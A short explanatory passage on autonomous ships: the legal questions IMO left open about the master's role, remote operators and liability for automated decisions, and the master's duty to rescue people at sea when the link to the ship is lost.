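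gCaptain lists the master's legal role, the duties of remote operators and liability for automated decisions among the questions that IMO's earlier review of its treaties left unresolved. The organisation's Legal Committee has since approved an updated work plan on autonomous ships, according to Polski Rejestr Statków's *Biuletyn IMO nr 06 2026 LEG 113* (2026).

The master also has a duty to help people in danger at sea, which matters if the collision has thrown a boat's crew into the water. Under the Code, a ship should have a rescue plan and equipment that people can use when no crew is on board. If the link is still down, the master cannot direct the ship to help and may have to rely on the coastguard or nearby vessels.
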